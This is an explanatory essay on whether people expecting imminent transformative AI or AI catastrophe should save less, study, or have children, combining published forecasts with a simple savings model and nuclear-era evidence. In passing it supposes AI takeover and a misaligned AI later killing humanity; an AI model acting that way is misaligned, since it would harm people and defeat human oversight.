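# Personal decisions made in the expectation of imminent advanced AI or AI catastrophe

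## What do people forecast, and why would it change how they live?

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He does not save for retirement because he thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. Elon Musk, as Mint pointed out in its report on Soares, tells people not to bother with retirement savings for a different reason: he expects AI and robots to make everyone rich.

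Some people who expect AI to transform or end human life within a decade or two have put off having children, left university or changed careers. Whether such choices make sense depends on what they expect and by when, but people in the field use the few terms for these forecasts rather loosely.

A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date of some milestone in AI. "Short timelines" means that much of the probability falls within the next few years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists several milestones that people have in mind: AI with some particular ability, AI that has taken over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everybody being dead. Which milestone matters depends on the decision. A student choosing a degree cares about when AI can do the job that the degree leads to,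 while someone saving for a pension cares about whether anyone will be alive to draw it, or will still need the money.

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and daily life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Authors define these terms differently, and forecast dates vary a lot as a result. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

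*p(doom)* is a person's probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people usually use the term for the probability of extinction within this century, which they distinguish from the probability of extinction if transformative AI arrives. A p(doom) without a date is nearly useless for planning a life, because someone who thinks such AI is very dangerous but eighty years away has little reason to change their pension plans.

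### Four futures

Growiec and Prettner sort predictions about transformative AI into "cornucopia", doom, and a middle view, popular with economists, that both the hopes and the fears are hugely exaggerated. A fourth possibility also matters to households, which is that the economy grows enormously rich while most people lose their income.

Growiec and Prettner explain that as long as production needs human thought, people and machines complement each other, so better machines make workers more valuable. Once machines can do every essential task, they become substitutes, and people find work only while they are cheaper than the machines. Growth then comes from adding computers and robots and is no longer limited by human labour. Growiec and Prettner think output could eventually grow at close to the historical pace of computing hardware, 20 to 30% a year. This leaves open who gets the output.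 In a *capital-dominated future*, the owners of the machines keep it, wages collapse, and people live on what they own or are given. In an *abundance future*, output is so plentiful and so widely shared that private savings hardly matter.

The technology is the same in both cases, and one could turn into the other. Tomas Pueyo, in *AI: How Do We Avoid Societal Collapse and Build a Utopia?*, expects full abundance eventually, but pictures a period just before it when machines do all the work and land, energy and raw materials are still scarce. People bid for beach houses in that period, so who gets one still depends on money.

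The two remaining cases are *catastrophe*, in which AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and the *ordinary future*, in which work, money and families continue much as they do now, but with better tools.

| Future | Saving | Study | Career | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Money for old age goes unused | A long degree may never pay back | Try to lower the risk, or do what is worthwhile now | A child's life may be short |
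| Abundance | Private savings hardly matter | Worth it for its own sake | Pay matters little | Children are well provided for |
| Capital-dominated | Ownership decides how people live, so save more | A degree pays only while wages last | Earn early and buy assets | Children depend on family wealth or public support |
| Ordinary | Save as usual | A degree pays about as it does now | Build skills over decades | The usual reasons for and against |

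A firm belief in AGI by 2028 is compatible with any of the first three futures in the table. Soares and Musk are both against saving for retirement, Soares because he expects catastrophe and Musk because he expects abundance. Someone with the same timelines who expects owners to keep the gains should save more. Short timelines alone therefore don't determine whether a person should save, and they determine little about the other choices.

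### The forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasts give the chance of a catastrophe by a certain date, and others give the date at which AI reaches a certain level of ability. News reports tend not to distinguish between the two.

Soares gives the highest probability of catastrophe of anyone discussed here. In a podcast that Centrum.cz's *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod* (2026) dates to 21 October 2026, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years above 50%. Mint's *'I don't save for retirement now'* (2026) quotes him as saying "we probably don't have a decade on the clock". He does not think extinction is inevitable, and he wants governments to stop companies from building the systems he fears.

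On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to get AI to act as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. The forecast was his personal view, not a company estimate, and he considers the risk from today's models low (Financial Express, *'AI could kill all humans'*, 2026).

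The same day a BBC presenter asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he too believed in a chance of more than 10% within a decade. Hinton answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, as NDTV reported in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* (2026). Because the presenter gave Hinton the 10% figure, his answer is not independent of Hubinger's estimate. Hinton used to put the danger 30 to 50 years off, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026).

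A month later Hinton told the *Guardian* that the chance of AI causing extinction was 10 to 20% over the coming decades, which is a different claim from 10% within one decade. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports his answer to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had complained that the number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton said he gives a number to convey that the danger is serious, not to make a prediction, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

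The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) panel are at the low end of the range. FRI regularly surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The panel was asked about AI causing the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The panel's probabilities are much lower than those at the other end of the range, even though the event is milder than extinction and the period is longer.

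*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that none of these numbers comes from a validated model or method, and that a government should not limit people's freedom based on guesses it cannot justify to the public. Hinton more or less concedes the first point. The second applies less to private people, who don't have to justify an unusual pension plan to anyone, though they still face the consequences if the guess is bad.

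Forecasts of AI's abilities have moved faster. The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI takeover, revises its dates every few months. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the group's dates moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

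Then on 5 November METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in a published study that AI capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could keep the best human researchers in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

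Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine calls this an outlier even among people who worry about extinction. It also reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's study, so outsiders cannot check the main reason for the new dates. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), rejects the fast forecasts altogether. He finds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap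 is growing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June from a survey in April and May, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. Because those dates are conditional on the 80%, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

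Different definitions do not explain this gap. The AI Futures Project gives about even odds that a system able to beat top experts will arrive before 2028, and that is if anything a harder test than FRI's. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the panel answered half a year before METR's study. Still, the panel's experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, a 35% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture or more, and a 30% chance that it will matter less than either.

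Planning around such dates is harder because they keep changing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* tracks individual forecasters, who moved their dates for AGI closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. A student who started a four-year degree in the autumn of 2025 therefore saw forecasts change direction before the end of the first year.

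### From a forecast to a chance of getting there

Estimating the danger from AGI requires both a forecast of when it will arrive and the chance that catastrophe follows. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50% chance of AGI before 2028. A person who thinks such AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe would therefore put the risk from AGI that arrives by then at 5%, while someone who thinks the chance is 90% would put it at 45%.

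With a probability of catastrophe in hand, the next step is the *survival probability*, the chance of reaching a given date without one. (Ordinary causes of death come on top.) It depends on the *annual hazard*, the chance that catastrophe comes in a given year if it has not come before. Suppose the hazard h stays constant. The chance of getting through t years is then e^(−ht), and a ten-year probability p fixes h:

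h = −ln(1 − p) / 10

A 10% chance over ten years gives a hazard of about 1.05% a year, and a 50% chance gives about 6.9%. Dividing 50% by ten gives 5%, which is too low. Each year's risk applies only if the world has survived until then, so ten years at 5% leave a 60% chance of survival rather than 50%.

The table applies the formula to the catastrophe forecasts, for someone 35 years from retirement. The thirty years used for Hinton's forecast is a guess at what he meant by "coming decades".

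| Forecast | Annual hazard, if constant | Chance of 35 years without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Soares: over 50% in ten years | over 6.9% | under 9% |
| Hubinger: over 10% in ten years | over 1.05% | under 69% |
| Hinton, September: about 10% in ten years | about 1.05% | about 69% |
| Hinton, October: 10–20% over coming decades | 0.35–0.74% | 77–88% |
| FRI experts: 2% by 2050 (at least 10% of people killed) | about 0.08% | about 97% |

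The figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on the assumption that the hazard stays constant, especially for a forecast like Soares's. A 50% risk in every decade leaves about a 9% chance of lasting 35 years, while a 50% risk in the first decade and none afterwards leaves a 50% chance. Soares's forecast covers only the next ten years, so it is consistent with both.

The danger could be concentrated in a short period or spread over a longer one. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity has to solve alignment on the first critical try. Someone who agrees should expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of transformative AI and to drop sharply if things go well. But their scenarios also include extinction long after a takeover, for instance when a misaligned AI gains a new capability. A pause in development could just delay the danger by a few years.

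A forecast of 50% can also come from not knowing whom to believe. Suppose a person gives even odds to two views, that the risk is 90% per decade and that it is 10%. Their risk for the first decade is 50%, the same as before. Yet their chance of surviving 35 years is about 35%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the 10% view is right. Each year without catastrophe is also evidence for that view.

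It also matters when in the decade the risk falls. A student starting a four-year degree might expect a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years. If the risk is the same each year, the student has a 76% chance of reaching the end of the degree. If the whole risk falls in the first two years, the chance is 50%, and if it falls in the last five, the degree ends before the risk begins.

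## Should someone who expects catastrophe save less for retirement?

A lower chance of surviving to retirement is a reason to save less for it, because the money is more likely to go unspent. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how much less to save and whether a forecast could be bleak enough to make saving nothing the right choice.

### People who have stopped

Soares has a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, from his time as an engineer at Google. He told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of the *Atlantic*, that he hasn't paid into it for a decade, Mint reported in October 2026. If he meant that literally, he stopped around 2016, years before ChatGPT came out. Matteo Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in the *Atlantic* in August 2025, had already quoted him on the subject as saying "I just don't expect the world to be around."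 Victor Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* repeated the quote in Futurism.

Tangermann also wrote, incorrectly, that Soares assumes AI has already guaranteed humanity's end. Soares told Thompson that he does everything he can to prevent it.

Soares's forecast also removes a common reason for saving more, which is to have money in case AI takes your job. He told Thompson that he is an "AI kills all humans" guy and joked that everyone will be at full employment the moment before they die, according to Mint.

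Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, doesn't put money into his 401(k) either. Tangermann writes that this is because Hendrycks expects humanity to be gone by the time he retires. But Hendrycks gave a different reason in May 2023, in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. He thought the long-run chance of a catastrophe was "pretty substantial", and he wanted to be able to get at his money in an AI-enabled war or some other disaster. That reason assumes he would be alive and need the money. He was explaining where he keeps his savings and didn't say he saves less.

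In the same report, Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, said they were taking an extra, very expensive holiday and not opening a college fund for their two young children. They expect AI to be smarter than most people by the time the children reach college age, a forecast about work and education that doesn't assume a catastrophe.

A Londoner who worries about AI wrote on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, about a conversation at a party in the summer of 2022. An AI alignment researcher told him that nobody at the researcher's workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The account is second-hand, written from memory, and doesn't name the workplace. Some readers replied that they still paid into their pensions. Another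 reader, who had just seen Google's Gemini 1.5 model, regretted every contribution.

These anecdotes probably give a skewed picture, because a researcher who has stopped saving for retirement makes a better story than one who still contributes every month. No survey appears to have asked people with short timelines how much they save, so it is unclear whether Soares is typical of people with his views.

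### How much less?

Economists often study saving with a model that has just two periods, work and retirement. Suppose a person earns y while working, saves an amount a at zero interest, and has no other income in old age. Three more numbers determine what they should save:

- s is the survival probability up to retirement.
- b is the weight the person puts on retirement compared with the present. It is below 1 for someone who is impatient, or who expects to be retired for fewer years than they work.
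- g is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. If g = 1, someone who spends twice as much gets half as much out of the next dollar. If g = 2, they get a quarter as much.

The value of one more dollar to somebody spending c is c^(−g). The person should keep saving until a dollar is worth as much in retirement as it is now, allowing for the chance that retirement never comes:

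(y − a)^(−g) = s·b·a^(−g)

Rearranging this gives the ratio of retirement spending to present spending, which is called k here, and then the share of income to save:

k = a / (y − a) = (s·b)^(1/g)

a / y = k / (1 + k)

If b = 0.5 and g = 1, someone who is sure of reaching retirement saves 33% of their income, and someone with a 50% chance saves 20%. With g = 2, the share falls only from 41% to 33%. In both cases, halving the chance of reaching retirement cuts saving by less than half, because someone who saves less will be poorer if they do reach old age, and each dollar will then matter more to them. This effect is stronger for people who are more risk-averse.

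Assuming a zero interest rate makes these shares unrealistically high for g = 2 but has little other effect. A higher return changes k by the same factor at every survival probability and doesn't change k at all when g = 1.

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, has proposed a much simpler rule, which is to multiply what you would normally save by the probability that transformative AI will *not* arrive before you plan to retire. If that probability is 50%, you would save half as much. In the two examples, the rule would mean saving 17% of income with g = 1 and 21% with g = 2, compared with 20% and 33% under the model.

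Denkenberger knew that his rule might recommend saving a bit too little. His first calculations suggested that a person who wants to be as confident as before of not running out of money should save somewhat more. He thought this mattered little because most of his readers were young and could revise their plans. He also made exceptions for people with a generous employer match and for those who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon and so have more use for savings.

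The rule's accuracy depends on the person. For someone with g = 1 who would normally save only 9% of their income, the model gives a savings rate of just under 5% when the survival probability falls to a half, so the rule is nearly right. The rule is least accurate for cautious people.

A bigger problem with using the rule for catastrophe is that Denkenberger's percentage is the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive, which can be far lower than the chance of surviving. Suppose somebody is 90% sure that such AI will come before they retire, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it does. Under the rule, they should save 10% of the normal amount. But their chance of surviving is 91%, which barely reduces saving in the model. Denkenberger gets the lower number because he expects most people who survive transformative AI to be very rich, a claim that needs its own defence.

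### When the right amount is zero

In the model as it stands, a person should always save something, however small s is, because the first dollar would be worth a lot to someone who retires with no money. But almost everyone in a rich country will have some other income in retirement, usually at least a state pension.

Suppose the person will receive a pension worth a share q of their working income. The same condition for the best amount now gives:

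a / y = (k − q) / (1 + k)

If k is no bigger than q, the person should save nothing. The table shows the share of income to save with b = 0.5, first with no pension and then with one worth 20% of working income. The survival probabilities are the ones calculated earlier for someone 35 years from retirement.

| Chance of reaching retirement | No pension, g = 1 | No pension, g = 2 | 20% pension, g = 1 | 20% pension, g = 2 |
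|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 41% | 20% | 30% |
| 97% (FRI's experts) | 33% | 41% | 19% | 29% |
| 69% (10% risk every decade) | 26% | 37% | 11% | 24% |
| 50% (50% risk in the first decade, then none) | 20% | 33% | 4% | 20% |
| 9% (50% risk every decade) | 4% | 18% | 0% | 1% |

The pension makes a lot of difference. With it, a fall in the survival probability from 100% to 50% cuts saving by four fifths if g = 1, so this person would save too much by following Denkenberger's rule. If g = 2, the same fall cuts saving by a third. Anyone who accepts the forecast of FRI's experts should reduce their saving by at most about 1% of their income, and even someone who expects a 10% risk every decade should still save a good deal.

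Soares's choice makes sense under the assumptions in the bottom row, where a person who expects a 50% risk every decade and has a modest pension coming should save next to nothing. In the row above, the danger passes after ten years, and a person with g = 2 should still save a fifth of their income. Soares's forecast covers only the first decade, so whether he should be saving depends on what he expects after that and how much money he already has.

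Existing savings have the same effect in the formula as a pension. Online critics have called Soares a millionaire who talks about not saving for retirement, according to tv3.lt's Lithuanian report *„Nustojau taupyti pensijai“*, which adds that there are no public figures on his wealth. If he is a millionaire, he had less reason to save than most people with his forecast, and he would be a poor example for a 25-year-old with no savings.

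The same forecast is also a much weaker reason to stop saving at sixty than at thirty, because retirement is closer. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% per decade, someone five years from retirement has a 71% chance of reaching it before a catastrophe, while someone fifteen years away has a 35% chance.

The choice of the weight b depends partly on one's view of personal identity. One reader of Denkenberger's proposal argued that if a person is only a chain of psychological connections, saving for old age is somewhat like saving for someone else, and more so the further away old age is. People who accept this should choose a lower b whether or not they expect AI catastrophe.

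In the model, saving is also a single choice, but people can revise their choice every year and save more if the danger seems to recede. However, someone who skipped ten years of saving $10,000 a year at a 5% return would need to put in about $126,000 from later pay to catch up.

### What American retirement accounts change

In the United States, a dollar saved for retirement can be worth quite a bit more than a dollar, because many employers add to what their staff put into a 401(k) and the government taxes the account lightly. The usual objection for someone with short timelines is that the money is locked up until age 59½.

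In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, Jeff Kaufman (2024), a programmer in Boston, addresses people who keep their savings in ordinary accounts because they expect either to be dead by retirement or not to need the money. He thinks the chance that they will want money at retirement is big enough to plan for, even if they are especially optimistic or pessimistic. He also thinks they misunderstand the drawbacks of retirement accounts.

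He compared an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), in which the saver pays income tax on the money before contributing it and no tax on its growth. In an ordinary account, the saver pays tax on the gain when selling, including the part due only to inflation.

A saver can get money out of a workplace Roth account early by moving it into a Roth IRA, which the individual holds directly, and then withdrawing their own contributions without tax or penalty. The growth is harder to reach, but Kaufman points to arrangements for fixed periodic payments and for various kinds of hardship. Some of these moves require the employer's permission or are possible only after the saver leaves the company. Kaufman doesn't recommend the accounts for money that someone will need soon, such as a deposit on a house.

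Retirement accounts also protect savings from some financial and legal trouble. In bankruptcy, creditors can't take roughly the first $1.5 million. Someone who loses a lawsuit keeps their 401(k) but may lose their IRA. Means tests for public assistance generally count ordinary savings but not retirement accounts.

This answers Hendrycks fairly well. If he loses his income in a disaster but courts and banks still work, he could withdraw much of the money in a Roth account, where it would be safer from creditors than in an ordinary brokerage account. A disaster that shuts down the firms that run retirement accounts may well shut down his ordinary broker too. His worry makes most sense for a disaster between these two, where he needs a large sum within days and his employer's plan is slow to release it.

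An employer's *match*, the money it adds to an employee's retirement savings, can make saving worthwhile even for someone who is certain they will never retire. Suppose an employee who pays 22% income tax puts $1,000 of their wages into a traditional 401(k), which takes the money before tax. The employer adds 50 cents for each dollar, so the account holds $1,500. The employee later leaves the job and withdraws everything before the age of 59½. After 22% income tax and a 10% penalty, they keep $1,020. They would have kept $780 if they had taken the $1,000 as wages, so they are $240 better off despite the penalty.

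Without the match, they would get $680 back, which is $100 less than if they had not contributed. They would break even with a match of about 15 cents on the dollar. These figures leave out investment growth and state taxes, and they assume that the employee has stayed long enough to keep the match, since some employers take it back from people who leave early.

For someone who would otherwise save the $780 elsewhere, the risk of catastrophe makes no difference to this comparison, because the money is useless either way if everyone dies. The risk does matter for someone who would otherwise spend the $780 now, because they need at least a 76% chance of living to collect the $1,020 for it to be worth more on average. At a 50% risk per decade, the chance of surviving four years is about 76%. So someone with a forecast like Soares's should still take a 50% match if they expect to change jobs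 within about three years, and should perhaps decline the match if they plan to stay for ten.

Without an employer match, someone who might need the money early does better with a Roth account, because they can withdraw their contributions without a penalty. They still have to decide whether to save the money at all.

### Giving the money away instead

Two years later, in May 2026, Kaufman (2026) wrote in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that he and his wife Julia should stop paying into their own retirement accounts so they could donate more. In 2025 they had given away 81% of their income, about $142,000. They took $72,000 out of their ordinary savings to do it, while still putting nearly $52,000 into retirement accounts.

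He still thinks the accounts are often a good way to protect savings. In 2024, though, he was comparing them with other places to keep money, and now he is comparing them with donations that might help make powerful AI less disastrous. He believes there is little time left to make such donations. The two-period model leaves them out because it treats present spending as a person's own consumption, where each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. For someone who thinks donating today lowers the risk for everyone, each extra dollar donated is worth almost as much as the last, and that can justify saving far less than a low survival probability alone would.

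Kaufman gave about a 10% chance that things would go so badly by 2028 that he wouldn't be around to write another post, but told readers not to put much weight on the number. He also thinks the chance of a financially normal world is "getting pretty small", and much of the chance of an abnormal one comes from futures in which people survive.

He would also have enough money if he turned out to be wrong. If he and his wife paid off their mortgage, they would have about $1 million left, which would provide $3,300 a month at a 4% annual withdrawal rate. They also get $4,800 a month from renting out parts of their house, which brings the total to nearly $100,000 a year before tax. Their net worth rose 18% after inflation in the year they gave away most of their income, because of the stocks in their retirement accounts. In the model's terms, they have a very large q.

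The example in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* applies poorly to people with less money, as the post's forum discussion shows. One reader pointed out that a couple who can give away 80% of their income and still get richer are close to being able to retire anyway. Another, who had far smaller savings, felt slightly anxious after reading the post and wondered whether to stop pushing to donate more and build up a solid pension first. Putting the pension first was probably the right choice for that reader.

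### Did fear of nuclear war reduce saving?

Many Americans have expected catastrophe before. At the end of 1983, 52% told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. That is about as bleak as Soares's forecast, although people might survive a world war. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. A few researchers studied whether people who expected a war were saving less, using national accounts, comparisons between countries, and interviews.

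In the first study of this question, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod took a standard equation for how much Americans save and added measures of how threatening nuclear war seemed at different times since the Second World War. He reasoned that a greater threat shortens people's time horizon and makes them less willing to put off spending. The results suggested this was true, but he didn't consider them conclusive.

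*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen rich countries over the years 1981 to 1984. With other influences on saving held constant, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower when the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10% higher.

That is suspiciously large. If he meant ten more people in every hundred, and each of them had been saving a fifth of their income and stopped completely, the country's saving rate would fall by two points. For it to fall by four, fear would have to change the behaviour of many people who never told a pollster that war was likely. It is at least as plausible that the fearful countries differed from the others in ways that the equation left out. The United States had unusually high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest household saving rates in the rich world,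 but there are plenty of other explanations for its low saving. With only nineteen countries, one or two like that can change the estimate a lot.

The best of this evidence comes from telephone surveys in April and October 1990 that asked individuals about both their fear of nuclear war and their finances. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) found that people who thought war more likely were less likely to be saving, as opposed to drawing down their savings. Greater fear was also associated with less favourable changes in actual saving and with lower plans for future saving relative to current saving. These associations held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

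Still, people's fears were not randomly assigned. Someone who expects a nuclear war may also be pessimistic about their job, or may prefer to spend now and use the threat of war to justify it. Statistical controls can account for these differences only to the extent that the interviewers asked about them. The timing is another problem, because between April and October 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait and the American economy entered a recession, which could have made people both more afraid and worse off.

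Russett and other colleagues later re-examined the national figures using a longer series of polls on Americans' expectations of nuclear war and a measure of expert opinion from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings* (Russett et al., 1994) reported that these expectations significantly reduced saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993. But American households saved a smaller share of their income at the end of the 1980s than at the beginning, even though fear of war had dropped sharply by then, so other factors evidently affected saving more than fear did.

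Together, the studies make it fairly believable that some people save less when they expect a catastrophe, as the two-period model implies. They don't help predict how much less people who fear AI will save, and they can't show that anyone was wise to save less.

The staff of the RAND Corporation, the Californian think tank where analysts worked out much of America's early nuclear strategy, supposedly didn't bother with their pensions because they were so sure that war was coming. Daniel Ellsberg, who became an analyst there in the late 1950s and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled in his memoirs that he and his colleague Alain Enthoven, both then in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's generous retirement plan because they didn't believe they would ever collect on it. Ellsberg lived to be 92 and could have used the money. The two men are a close parallel to Soares, since they were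 experts acting on their own forecast with their own money. But Ellsberg's account covers only the two of them, which is little evidence about the rest of the staff.

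## What if AI brings abundance, or makes owning capital decisive?

Another reason people give for not saving is that they expect AI to bring abundance. On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk told people not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI to be smarter than all humans combined by 2030 and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people, after which everyone would get a "universal 'you can have whatever you want' income". In July he told the *Economist* that money would be irrelevant by 2036, because people only want it for goods and services, and machines will make more of both than anyone could use (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

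Someone on an internet forum has made a similar argument to diligent savers in their twenties to forties. If superintelligence kills everyone, their savings are wasted. If it goes well, prices will fall so far that one dollar a month might cover everything a person needs. Either way, the poster concluded, money saved for more than twenty years will return almost nothing.

The optimistic half of this argument is right only if output grows enormously, the gains reach nearly everybody, and little that people want still has to be bought.

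### Would everyone be rich?

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, estimates that AI will add only about 1% to the economy by 2035, Moneywise reports. Growiec and Prettner think full automation could eventually bring growth of 20% a year or more, and at 20% the economy would be six times larger in ten years. Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024, when AI could do much less, but history favors the slower forecast. The Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager, in a piece republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), points out that railways, the telegraph and electricity transformed life without an abrupt jump in growth, which averaged just under 2% a year from 1850 to 1929. If AI is like them, she expects share prices to rise, but not enough to make up for how little Americans have saved.

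Enormous growth alone wouldn't make savings useless. Suppose machines make everything ten times cheaper, and a retired person has only savings to live on. An extra dollar buys ten times as much as before, but the person already has ten times as much of everything. With a risk aversion of g = 1, as defined in the two-period model, these effects cancel exactly, so the dollar matters as much as before. With g = 2 it still matters a tenth as much. Savings become pointless only if the person also gets a large income without working or owning anything.

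Musk's advice therefore depends mostly on who gets the output, and Fortune (2026) noted that he has said little about how his universal high income would work. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to India's prime minister, thinks it would bankrupt any country that tried it, according to Moneywise. He is probably right about today's economies. But if output grew sixfold, a 5% tax would raise an amount equal to 30% of what the country produces now. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argues in *Dos Capital* that under full automation a very small tax could let everybody live in luxury, provided people still run the government and can collect the tax.

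Governments might not do this. The investor Vinod Khosla replied to Musk in July that money would be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to Lichtenberg, who also reports Khosla's warning that a small elite could thrive while everyone else struggles. The New Zealand economist Shamubeel Eaqub similarly said in RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) that the world lacks mechanisms for making everyone equally well off. Eaqub works for a firm that manages retirement savings, so he has an interest in people saving. Musk and Khosla likewise have an interest in people believing in AI.

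Eaqub added that someone who saves will be fine whether or not things turn out better than expected. That's true, but a person who saves a fifth of their income for thirty years has a fifth less to spend during those years.

Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) argues that AI won't leave people jobless, but that paying them a lot of money not to work would. This is a fair worry if there is still plenty of useful work for people to do, but there isn't in the future Musk describes.

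Schrager thinks old people will still want to pay for human company and human carers, whose wages would probably rise as everything else got cheaper. If AI cures cancer, people will also have more years of retirement to pay for. A reader of the forum post thought money might buy earlier access to new treatments while they were scarce. These are mostly reasons to have savings during the transition. Musk's forecast of falling prices is another, because savings would then buy more for as long as money still mattered.

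### If income comes from ownership

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make the opposite forecast in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). Like Growiec and Prettner, they think machines make workers more valuable only while production still needs people. That need has helped keep capital owners' share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40%. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the robots' owners once robots can do all the work.

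Many people would enter such a world with no wealth. About a quarter of Americans have none or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel think this is almost the worst kind of capital to hold, because a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help build robots. The owner can still live in it, though, which matters a lot if their wages have stopped. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that if AI takes many people's jobs, those who had saved little would be unable to support themselves.

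Trammell and Patel advise savers to start accumulating capital as early as possible, take unusually large risks, and get into private AI firms. But this advice is for people who care about their place in the future distribution of wealth rather than their "absolute future budget". Someone who just wants a comfortable old age doesn't need to keep up with the heirs of today's billionaires. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, without ageing or dying, even if other people owned galaxies.

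Their forecast is also an extreme case. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that workers' share of income could fall from 60% to 30% and stay there. For it to reach zero, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour without limit. Rapid progress works against such growth because it makes last year's AI obsolete, and investors have to earn enough to replace it. A smaller share wouldn't necessarily make workers poorer. If their share halved while output quadrupled, their total pay would double.

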